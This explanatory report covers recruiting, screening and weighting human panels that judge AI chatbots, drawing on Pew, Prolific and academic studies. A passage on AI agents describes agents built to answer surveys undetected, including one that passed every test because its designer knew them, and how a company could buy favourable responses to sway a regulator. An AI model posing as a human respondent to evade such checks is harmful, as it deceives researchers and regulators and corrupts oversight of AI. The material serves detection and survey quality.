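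About 95% of the people approached never joined, so a panel of 1,000 would have required about 20,000 approaches. The Markup attributes this in one place to the technical requirements, since members needed a desktop or laptop computer, the Chrome browser and an active Facebook account. In another, it says people chose not to take part because they distrusted the program or worried about privacy. Both reasons were probably important, but they need different remedies. A phone version could have brought in people without computers, but not people who didn't want a news organisation's software in their Facebook account. Recording whether each person stopped at the invitation, the technical check, the download or the sign-in would have separated the two reasons.

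The Markup published the make-up of the panel for December 2020, counting only members who had stayed connected and sent at least 20 recordings.

| Group | Share of panel | Share of US adults or voters |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 51% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6% | 16% |
| No education beyond high school | 16% | 38% |
| Aged 45–64 | 41% | About 33% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | About 21% |
| Trump voters, among those who voted | 31% | 47% |

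The age figures in the last column differ from The Markup's, which seem to include children in the total. Compared with the adult population, the panel had too many middle-aged people and too few people over 65, although The Markup calls it older than the population. Part of the shortage of Hispanic panellists may also come from counting each person under only one race or ethnicity, as in the American Prolific study described earlier.

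The Markup links the shortage of Trump voters to conservatives' tendency to trust polls less, which was also a problem for election pollsters. It had the survey company replace people who left, and *Launching Citizen Browser* reports that the panel stayed at around 1,000 members. But the Living Library's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* quotes a total of 2,601 participants between December 2020 and early March 2021, more than two for each place on the panel. By Digiday's count, over 3,500 people signed up. Facebook also changed its code, which made data collection difficult for a while, so a gap in someone's recordings didn't necessarily mean they had quit.

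The panel still produced useful comparisons. The Markup found that very few news stories about the Capitol riot of January 2021 reached both the Trump voters and the Biden voters on the panel. Because this finding compares the two groups with each other, it can hold even if the panel didn't have the right number of Trump voters. But it depends on the Trump voters who installed the program seeing much the same news as those who refused. If those who refused were more distrustful of the media, their feeds may have been different.

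### Recruiting across countries and languages

International panels also have to deal with language, and three large projects did so very differently. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers on Prolific in late 2023 to chat with 21 AI models and rate their answers. They used representative samples for the UK and US. For other countries, they ran 33 separate studies so that countries with many active workers couldn't take all the places, and they balanced each study by gender where they could.

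The participants were born in 75 countries, but the panel was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even the two representative samples differed somewhat from recent census figures. Some participants lived in or came from countries with no study of their own, and Kirk and colleagues suggest their profiles may have been outdated or incorrect. PRISM shows that separate country quotas can widen a panel's geography, but Kenyans who speak English and have an hour free for an online study aren't typical of the country's population.

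Two years later, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta included people who don't speak English. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they had YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The national samples matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Participants read chatbot answers in their country's language, but Indians had to choose between Hindi and English, which excluded people who read only Tamil or Bengali. The researchers also published Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. They balanced those samples only on age, gender and ethnicity.

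Zhang and colleagues also found that a well-recruited panel is of limited use if the options it judges are all alike. When they asked 21 AI models everyday questions, only 15% of typical sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, so people who wanted such an answer usually couldn't have voted for one. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

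Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, reached far more countries by giving people very small tasks inside mobile apps. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) reports more than two million votes on AI-generated images, collected in a few days from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Each person saw up to three pairs of images in a session of about 12 seconds, with the text translated into their phone's language. The system could reach people who would never open a Prolific account or sit through a 70-minute study like PRISM.

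The paper, written by Rapidata employees, calls the results "truly representative", but its own figures don't support that. The panel had too many Africans, too few people from Asia and North America, and a lot of young people. Many participants didn't give their gender as male or female, or didn't answer the question. The paper compares the panel with the world population only by continent, so readers can't tell whether the Asian participants came mostly from a few countries. The format is much better suited to choosing quickly between two pictures than to judging a long answer about mixing medicines.

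### Probability panels and community organisations

The regulator still has 63 empty places, and offering more money won't reach people who never joined the pool. A probability panel can reach some of them because it recruits from a list of the population. The first survey is expensive because the organiser pays for letters, follow-up calls and sometimes equipment for people who aren't online. Later surveys are cheaper because they reuse the same panel, so buying places on an existing panel is usually more realistic than building one. This may still not fill the regulator's places, since even a large national panel may include only a few dozen older Black people who take heart medication.

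A small probability sample is more useful as a check on a crowd panel. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, or wider after weighting. If the crowd panel accepts 75% of the chatbot's answers and the probability sample accepts 60%, the crowd panel is very likely too favourable. The regulator could conclude little from a difference of 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

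Community organisations are a better way to fill the 63 places. A heart charity or a church may know people who would ignore a stranger's invitation but trust one from the organisation. Its members may also notice things that others miss. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of Twitter images from gang-involved young people in Chicago. People with ties to the community judged the images significantly differently from social work graduate students who had trained for the task.

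The rewards are a small part of the cost of recruiting this way, because the regulator would also have to pay the organisation for its time, and perhaps for travel, translation or computer help. The organisation reaches people who already have some connection to it, and its staff may invite those they expect to be cooperative or to share their views. The regulator should ask the organisation for a record of how many people it invited and how many refused, and keep the recruits' answers separate from those of the 37 crowd workers until it has compared the two groups.

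## Checking that panellists are real, attentive and answering for themselves

A full panel can still include people who didn't read the questions, lied about who they are or took their answers from a chatbot, and some panellists may be bots. These four problems need different remedies, and a test designed for one can miss the others or exclude honest people.

### Four problems

Inattention is the most ordinary problem, since honest people's minds wander, especially during long, dull or badly paid tasks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. The main remedy is a shorter, clearer, better-paid task. Dropping everyone who misses a single attention check, such as an instruction to tick "disagree", will exclude some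 people who answered everything else carefully.

False identity is harder to spot because someone lying about who they are may still read every question carefully. The same article describes research led by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, on Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor data. The researchers showed these workers pictures of things with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that the workers were real people, and the team found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Platforms can check identity documents, and the organiser of a small panel can hold short video calls. A vocabulary test is riskier because it could also exclude immigrants who live in the US.

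A real panellist may use AI to answer, in which case the opinion may not be theirs. If the panel is judging a chatbot, the organiser may be paying for one AI system's evaluation of another. Organisers can ask panellists not to use AI and check for signs of pasted text, while platforms can look for people who repeatedly use AI.

A fully automated respondent is software that completes the whole survey. It may be a simple script that clicks at random, or an AI agent (a chatbot that can operate a web browser). The defences against both are strict checks when people open accounts and tests of how the answers were entered.

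Mistaking inattentive people for bots can lead to the wrong remedy. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Sulik objected that they had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots, although people often fail them too. An organiser who believed the original figure might have bought bot-detection software instead of making the survey less tedious.

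### Pew's test of three screening methods

Bogus respondents answer insincerely or lie about themselves, usually to collect payment. Common checks, such as removing people who finish very quickly or always choose the same option, miss most of them, according to *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). Mercer's study for Pew Research Center therefore tested three other methods on 11,114 US adults from a survey marketplace in November 2024.

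The trap questions asked about things that almost certainly weren't true of anyone in the survey. 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. 18% said yes to at least one of the four traps, which left 9,151 people who said yes to none. If the false answers had been independent, about 29% would have said yes to at least one, so the same people must often have said yes to several. An organiser whose panel judges chatbots could similarly ask panellists whether they use a made-up chatbot.

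The second method was Sentry, a CloudResearch product that asks a few questions before a survey and checks people's devices and locations. It would have excluded nearly half the sample, leaving 5,745. Most of those who failed had given an unsatisfactory written answer.

For the third method, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked for a match in a commercial file of registered voters. Only 49% agreed, and 73% of those matched, leaving 3,977 respondents.

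Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer looked for signs of carelessness among those who remained. Pew weighted each group to match the adult population on traits such as age, gender, education and ethnicity before calculating the figures below.

| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
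| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an unsatisfactory written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average order effect, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Panellists who agree with everything are a particular problem when the question is whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable. If 10% of a panel say yes to everything and 70% of the others accept the answers, the panel's acceptance rate will be 73%.

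The order effect is how much more often people choose an option when it comes first. Suppose a share *c* of the panel always picks the first of two options, and a share *p* of everyone else prefers option A. Option A gets (1 − *c*)*p* + *c* of the votes when it comes first and (1 − *c*)*p* when it comes second, so the order effect is *c*. On one Pew immigration question, an option got 43% when it came first and 34% when it came second, which suggests that about 9% of respondents were picking whatever came first. An organiser can measure the effect by randomly swapping the order of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", or two chatbots' places on the screen, which also divides the careless votes evenly between the options.

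The trap questions did about as well as the prescreening and kept 3,406 more people. Matching to the voter file made the data worse, mainly because it removed people who wanted privacy. Only 3% of those who refused to give their details said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also matched a real voter, possibly by giving someone else's details. An organiser who demands names from a panel on surveillance or data protection may lose the people who care most about the subject.

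The methods also affected demographic groups differently. Trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than White ones, and prescreening 19 points more often, but the gap for voter-file matching was 6 points. Trap questions and prescreening flagged men more often than women, by 9 and 6 points, while voter-file matching removed men and women at about the same rate.

Trap questions flagged graduates 11 points more often than people with some college education, and flagged people with no education beyond high school 7 points more often than that same group. Prescreening flagged the high school group most, 13 points more often than graduates. The table shows the average order effect in each group, starting with the group where it was largest before screening.

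| Group | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 12 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Aged 18–29 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Aged 30–49 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Men | 9 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Black | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| High school or less | 8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| College graduates | 7 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| White | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Women | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Some college | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
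| Aged 50–64 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Aged 65 or over | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Screening out bogus respondents made the estimate of the 2024 election less accurate. The unscreened sample showed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump tied, and every screening method moved the estimate towards Harris, although Trump won by about 2 points. Mercer's explanation is that the sincere respondents included too many Harris supporters, while bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything favoured the winner, Joe Biden, by 34 to 51 points.

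Removing the bogus respondents therefore exposed an error that their answers had masked. The same could happen on a panel with too many AI enthusiasts and too many people clicking at random. An organiser shouldn't judge a check by whether it brings the result closer to what they expected.

### Why bogus answers gather in some groups

Trap questions and prescreening were most likely to flag people who said they were under 30 or Hispanic. Many of them had probably given a false age or ethnicity, so Mercer doesn't conclude that young or Hispanic people are careless. Researchers often look for members of these groups, so claiming to belong to one gets a bogus respondent into more surveys. Surveys also tend to ask about Hispanic origin as a yes/no question, so people who say yes to everything are recorded as Hispanic. Pew's list of birth years began with 2006, which may have added to the problem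 because anyone who picked the top option was recorded as 18.

A few bogus panellists can make up a large share of a small group. Suppose 50 people on a panel of 1,000 are bogus and half of them claim to be Hispanic, while 10% of the 950 sincere panellists are Hispanic. The panel will appear to have 120 Hispanic members, of whom 25, or 21%, are bogus, compared with 5% of the whole panel. This helps explain why Pew's earlier comparison found errors nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for adults in general.

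Removing panellists who fail checks can reveal a shortage of some group or create one. If 200 of 1,000 panellists say they are under 30 and 80 of them are bogus, removing those 80 leaves 120 young people among 920, or 13%. The panel never had the 20% it seemed to have, and the organiser needs to recruit more young people. But if honest 70-year-olds fail a check because the print is too small, removing them makes the panel younger than it was. To tell these cases apart, the organiser can check how those who failed answered the other questions. Bogus respondents will often show other signs of carelessness, such as claiming to use an invented chatbot, whereas people who missed the small print should answer the rest normally.

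### How often panellists use a chatbot

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether panellists answer for themselves. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 experienced Prolific workers to the times when those workers were doing studies, and had an AI model read the conversations that overlapped. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 7,100 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and this share did not detectably increase over more than three years.

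Most of these workers (68%) had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but few did so often. The 21 heaviest users each made more than 200 assisted submissions, together accounting for 64% of the total. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same as the rest. They also paid for all 60 in which the chat showed that the study prohibited AI. Just over half of the assisted submissions included help with a fixed-format answer, such as a choice or a rating, and most panels judge AI using answers of this kind. Prolific's optional detector for AI-assisted answers checks only written answers.

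The 1% figure could be too low, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all the workers sampled used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figure is an average over many kinds of task, so the rate in an individual study could be much higher. AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies.

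In a separate survey, Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Some lists included a statement about having used AI on a study, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it suggested that 14% had done so. The gap between 11% and 14% could be chance, so there is no clear sign that people lied when asked directly.

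Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied behaviour during a single five-minute survey about drones. They suspected AI use when participants repeatedly copied and pasted in certain ways or admitted using it, which applied to 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With only 50 people, the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. They also could not confirm who had used AI.

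Xu and Malkin tested two remedies. When they asked 50 other people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, their method flagged none of them. The drop from four people to zero could be chance, but asking takes almost no effort. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, and suspected AI use fell to around 28%, though they call this a minimum. However, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data, so making AI harder to use doesn't ensure that people take the survey seriously.

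Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use in their data named unusually fast completion as a clue. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were slower, taking about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, though that difference could be chance.

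### How often the panellist is a machine

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) collected 13 samples, totalling 5,200 respondents, from ten platforms. Their tool flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as automated and at most 1% on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives the figures as about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of roughly 4,800 from the other 12 samples. Most of the flagged respondents were probably simple scripts, because their responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real AI agents did better than humans on nearly every measure.

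Prolific has a financial interest in this result. It funded the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors, including Gordon. Rothschild used to advise the company. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, cites the study while promoting the company's checks and its offer to refund twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. The letter also uses the study to argue that platforms that run their own panels, like Prolific, are better value than marketplaces. By the letter's figures, a respondent who meets a 90% quality threshold costs $8.26 on such platforms and $74.43 on marketplaces.

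In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But a tool that wrongly flags 2% of human surveys could still flag none out of 124, and a 2% error rate could account for all the flags outside Mechanical Turk. The trial is also weak evidence that the tool would catch agents unlike the five it was tested on.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took their survey in person. These people failed some of the tests more than 16% of the time, so those tests would have made any platform appear to have many bots. The researchers used the five tests that best separated humans from AI agents. Only 2.4% of the people surveyed in person failed at least one of the five,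 compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

An estimate of the share of automated respondents has to allow for humans who fail the tests. If *q* is the share of responses that fail, *f* is the failure rate among humans and *s* is the share of automated respondents that the tests catch, the automated share is (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). If the tests catch every automated respondent, the estimate for Prolific is (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues had only 200 respondents from Prolific, so the difference from the verified humans could be due to chance. People at home may also fail because they look things up or paste text, which they are less likely to do with a researcher watching.

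Excluding suspicious responses can change what a study finds about AI. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, with an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Mechanical Turk respondents initially gave a much higher average rating than the verified humans, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the suspicious responses. If those responses came from software, removing them corrected the result. But some may have come from people who use AI and sincerely approve of it, and excluding those people would make a panel too critical of AI.

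### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% | Not studied |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Workers who had ever used AI on a study, by their own account | 11–14% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI in one survey | 8% | 84% |
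| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that a tool flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses that failed any of five tests for automation | 6% | 41% |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. If 100 people each do 100 studies and 68 of those people use ChatGPT once, 68% of the people have used it but only 0.68% of the submissions are affected. A person who gets help with one answer is also very different from software that completes the whole survey.

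The signals of AI use also differ between studies. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with a written question. That is at most an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy unfamiliar words to look them up. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 31% of their responses and did not consider that suspicious by itself.

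Mechanical Turk performed far worse in all three studies that included it. Amazon has since closed the site, so its figures are mainly useful for showing how bad a pool can get. An organiser using Prolific might expect AI to affect a few per cent of ratings, and more if the task requires long written answers.

### The dispute over AI agents

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could answer surveys coherently without being detected, and called such systems a potential existential threat to online surveys. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) extended the warning to reaction-time experiments. Several of its 39 participants on Prolific had response times resembling those of a simulated bot, which is only weak evidence that bots produced the data.

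*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing an agent can complete a survey doesn't show that many agents are doing so. It distinguishes a person who asks a chatbot for help, a person who gives an agent a survey link, and an agent that takes part in a platform's studies without human involvement. The last would need a credible account and history, and would have to get past checks that compare behaviour across many studies. The reply also objects that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that a later paper by Westwood and a colleague reported AI use in a real sample without including the questionnaire.

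Gordon and Rothschild, who worked on the Prolific-funded study, also co-wrote this reply with three others. They disclose their links to Prolific. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026, and they posted it online.

Westwood declined an invitation to work on the Prolific study and says outsiders can't verify its results because the company hasn't let them test the tool. Each side relies on something other researchers can't examine. But the two sides agree on more than the word "existential" suggests. Westwood accepts that people rushing through surveys for money are probably still the most common problem, but thinks groups who trade in accounts could build better agents than a professor can.

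The evidence on how common agents are now favours Rothschild and colleagues, partly because Zhang and colleagues also found low rates on some platforms without using Prolific's tool. But neither study could count agents that passed every test. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could pass as human. Their tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the survey, but never caught the one whose designer knew the tests in full. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

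The cost of running agents should deter someone who takes surveys for money, but not a company whose chatbot needs a regulator's approval. At that price, 500 favourable responses would cost about $3,100, though the company would also need 500 places on the panel. Organisers of high-stakes panels should therefore worry about agents even if they are rare in ordinary research, and should keep their tests secret and change them often.

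### Deciding whom to exclude

Researchers have no settled rule for handling suspicious answers. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 44 had seen AI-generated text in their crowd data. Of those 44, 57% had excluded such answers, 27% had kept and labelled them, and 14% had kept them without special treatment. Some had done more than one of these. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

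An organiser should write down the exclusion rules before seeing any results. Five optional checks give 32 possible combinations, and if the verdict is close, the chatbot may pass under some and fail under others. The rules should say which checks count, how many a person must fail to be excluded, and whether that person will be replaced by someone from the same group. They should also keep exclusion separate from payment, because the evidence against any one person is often weak. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected.

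It's worth trying the checks first on a few dozen people the organiser knows to be real, including some who use screen readers, dictate their answers or read in a second language. If many of them fail a check, the organiser should fix or drop it. Attention checks should also use items on which sincere people agree, such as a chatbot answer that recommends bleach for a headache, because a contested item would only remove dissenters.

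Checks for automated respondents are safer when they combine several signals. Suppose 1% of a panel of 1,000 is automated, and a test catches all ten of those respondents but also flags 2.4% of the humans. It will flag about 24 humans, so about 70% of the respondents it flags will be genuine. Requiring a second sign, such as a yes to a trap question, would spare most of these humans but might miss some of the automated respondents.

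In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that tools for detecting AI-written text did little better than chance against agents that imitated a particular person. Combining several behavioural clues raised the average score by 0.14 over the best existing tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The organiser should then report the result and the panel's make-up both before and after exclusions. Readers who see only the final figures cannot tell how much the result changed because the mix of people changed. Suppose the regulator starts with 1,000 people, of whom 380 are 55 or over, and 75% of the panel accept the chatbot's answers. After exclusions, 900 people remain, including 300 aged 55 or over, and 77% accept the answers. If acceptance is 18 percentage points lower among people aged 55 or over than among younger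 people, the older group's smaller share of the panel accounts for about 0.8 of the 2-point rise.

Some fake answers will probably survive any set of checks. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, recommends testing how much they could affect the result. Suppose the share of favourable answers is *r*, the pass mark is *m*, and every fake answer is favourable. The chatbot would then fail on the real answers alone only if more than (*r* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of all answers were fake. With a result of 77% and a pass mark of 73%, this threshold is about 15%, well above the estimates for AI use in individual surveys on Prolific but far below those for Mechanical Turk.

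## Panel size, weighting and combining judgements

After exclusions, the regulator must combine the remaining ratings into a verdict. If 1,000 panellists each judge 20 of the chatbot's answers, it has 20,000 ratings, but it learns much less from them than it would from 20,000 people giving one rating each. Someone who distrusts medical chatbots may reject most of the answers, so after that person's first five ratings, the other 15 add little.

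### Ratings and people

The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of ratings per person. The correlation *r* is 0 if one person's ratings are no more alike than strangers' ratings, and it rises towards 1 as people become more consistently strict or lenient. If *m* is 20 and *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 20,000 ratings by 6.7 gives an effective sample size of about 2,985, which is the number of independent, equally weighted ratings that would be just as precise.

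If about 65% of the ratings are favourable, the margin of error is therefore 1.7 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 20,000 ratings as independent would report a margin of 0.7 points. The easiest way to avoid this mistake is to average each panellist's 20 ratings into one score and calculate the margin from the 1,000 scores.

Asking each person for more answers soon adds little to the effective sample size. With 100 answers each, a panel of 1,000 people would produce 100,000 ratings, but the effective sample size would rise only to about 3,257, and more answers per person could never raise it above 1,000/0.3, or about 3,333. Doubling the panel to 2,000 people with 20 answers each would raise it to about 5,970.

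The number of items also limits precision, because the 20 answers are only a sample of what the chatbot might say. Suppose the share of the public who would accept an answer has a standard deviation of 15 points across answers. A random selection of 20 answers then leaves a margin of about 6.6 points on the chatbot's overall acceptance rate, even if every adult in the country judges them. The regulator could instead draw 200 answers and give each panellist a random 20 of them. The work and the pay stay the same, but the margin due to the choice of answers falls to about 2.1 points. But each answer then gets only about 100 ratings, so the margin on any single answer is about 10 points.

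Small groups have wide margins of error too. For the 150 panellists aged 55 or over, the margin on a single answer that they all judge is about 8 points when opinion is evenly split, and halving it would take 600 people. Averaging over 20 answers reduces it to about 4.6 points.

### Weighting the medication panel

These margins are all calculated as if the panel resembled the population, but the regulator's panel does not. For simplicity, suppose that each panellist gives one overall verdict on the chatbot and that acceptance falls with age as follows.

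| Age | Share of adults | Share of panel | Weight | Accept the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 35–54 | 32% | 35% | 0.91 | 70% |
| 55 or over | 38% | 15% | 2.53 | 50% |

The true acceptance rate among adults is 65.4%, but the rate in the panel is 72.0% because the panel has too many young people. The regulator can correct this by giving each panellist a weight equal to their age group's share of adults divided by that group's share of the panel. Each older panellist then counts as about two and a half people, and the weighted acceptance rate is exactly 65.4%.

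Weighting reduces precision, because the result now depends heavily on 150 people. The effective sample size is *n*/(1 + CV²), where *n* is the number of panellists and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Here it is 1,000/1.435, or about 697, and the margin of error grows from 2.9 points to 3.5. That increase is small compared with the 6.6-point error that weighting removes.

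Now suppose that 60% of the older panellists accept the chatbot but only 50% of all older adults would, perhaps because the pool attracts older people who are comfortable with technology. The raw result is 73.5%, and weighting lowers it only to 69.2%, which is still 3.8 points too high. If the pass mark is 67%, the chatbot passes when it should fail.

Weighting by age assumes that, within each age group, people who joined the panel and people who didn't would accept the chatbot at the same rate. That assumption failed for the oldest group, but the weighted data would not reveal this because their age mix matches the population's.

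Weighting can even increase an error. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) gives the example of a political survey in which few people with less education take part, and those who do are unusually interested in politics. Weighting by education gives these respondents more influence. Similarly, if 90% of the regulator's older panellists accepted the chatbot, weighting would move the result from 78.0% to 80.6%, further from the true 65.4%.

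### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to split the error in an unweighted result into three parts. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

*N* is the size of the population and *n* the size of the sample, so the middle term shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much opinions vary in the population. For a yes-or-no question it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true acceptance rate, so it is largest when opinion is evenly split. *ρ* is the correlation between joining the panel and accepting the chatbot across the whole population, with each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is positive if people who accept the chatbot are more likely to join.

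For the panel with the 73.5% result, *N* is about 260 million US adults and *n* is 1,000, so the middle term is about 510. With a true rate of 65.4%, *σ* is 0.476. A correlation of about 0.00033 is then enough to produce the whole 8.1-point error.

The correlation is so small because hardly anyone joined the panel. About 4.3 in every million people who accept the chatbot joined, compared with 2.9 in every million who don't, so those who accept it were about one and a half times as likely to join. Recruiting 10,000 people in the same way would lower the middle term to about 161 but raise the correlation to about 0.001, so the error would stay at 8.1 points.

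With an error of that size, the 1,000 panellists are about as accurate as a random sample of about 35 adults. Meng did a similar calculation for a survey of the 2016 US presidential election. A correlation of −0.005 between people taking part and saying they would vote for Donald Trump made answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

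The identity is exact because it only rearranges the definition of the error. It assumes that people's recorded answers are true, so bogus answers would add a separate error. The regulator can't use it to correct a result, because calculating *ρ* requires the true acceptance rate. The identity is more useful for testing a claim that a panel is accurate because it is large.

### Weighting on several traits

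The regulator may also need to correct for education, ethnicity or chatbot use. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) describes the usual method, raking. The analyst adjusts the weights until the panel matches the population on age, then adjusts them for education. The second step disturbs the match on age, so the analyst repeats both steps until neither changes the weights much.

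Raking needs only the population total for each trait, but like separate quotas, it can leave the panel with far too few older people without degrees. It can also produce extreme weights, so that one unusual panellist counts as 20 people. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this. In the first medication example, capping them at 2 would raise the effective sample size from 697 to about 789 but leave the result 1.3 points too high.

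Arletti and colleagues also explain propensity weighting, which needs a second sample that represents the population. The analyst combines the two samples, estimates how likely a person with given traits is to be in the crowd panel, and gives more weight to panellists whose traits made them unlikely to be in it. This is useful for traits that a census doesn't record. For example, if a good national survey has asked how often people use chatbots, the regulator could ask its panellists the same question and use the answers in the weighting.

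*Know your population and know your model* (Kennedy and Gelman, 2019) recommends a more ambitious method, multilevel regression with post-stratification. The analyst divides the population into cells, one for each combination of traits, and looks up how many people each cell contains. The analyst then fits a statistical model to the panel's answers to estimate the acceptance rate in every cell, even those with few or no panellists. Finally, the analyst averages these rates, weighting each by the number of people in its cell.

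The model estimates small cells partly from the answers of similar people. Suppose the panel has four Black women over 55 with degrees, and all four accept the chatbot. Four people are too few to conclude that every such woman in the country would accept it. If the answers of panellists who share some of these traits suggest an acceptance rate of 60%, the model might estimate 68% for this group. If the panel had 64 such women and all accepted, the estimate would be much closer to 100%. Petrova and colleagues used a version of this method to estimate their overall ranking of chatbots.

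Kennedy and Gelman doubt that the method would help much with a sample of only 50 people, and it can't be used to estimate what older people think if the sample contains only students. It also needs population figures for each combination of traits, and these may not exist for a trait such as experience of discrimination. It relies on the same basic assumption as simple weighting, so it won't correct the result if older panellists are more favourable than older people in general.

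### How well weighting works

Researchers can test weighting by asking questions they already know the answers to. In 2023, Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* compared three opt-in samples and three probability panels with government figures on 28 subjects, including smoking, employment and voting. Pew surveyed about 5,000 people in each sample in 2021 and weighted all six samples to match the population on traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and education.

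The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, about twice the 2.6 points for the probability panels. Even the best opt-in sample, at 5.0 points, did worse than the worst probability panel, at 3.0. But the error depended heavily on the subject. All six samples were accurate on how people had voted in 2020, while the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points. The probability panels did poorly on turnout in the election, which they overstated by 8 or 9 points.

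Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates among demographic subgroups* reports that opt-in samples had an average error of 11.2 percentage points for people aged 18–29 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 for people aged 65 or over. Pew attributes much of this to bogus answers, which weighting can't fix because it relies on self-reported age and ethnicity. If a panel has too few young people, weighting may give extra influence to someone who only claims to be young.

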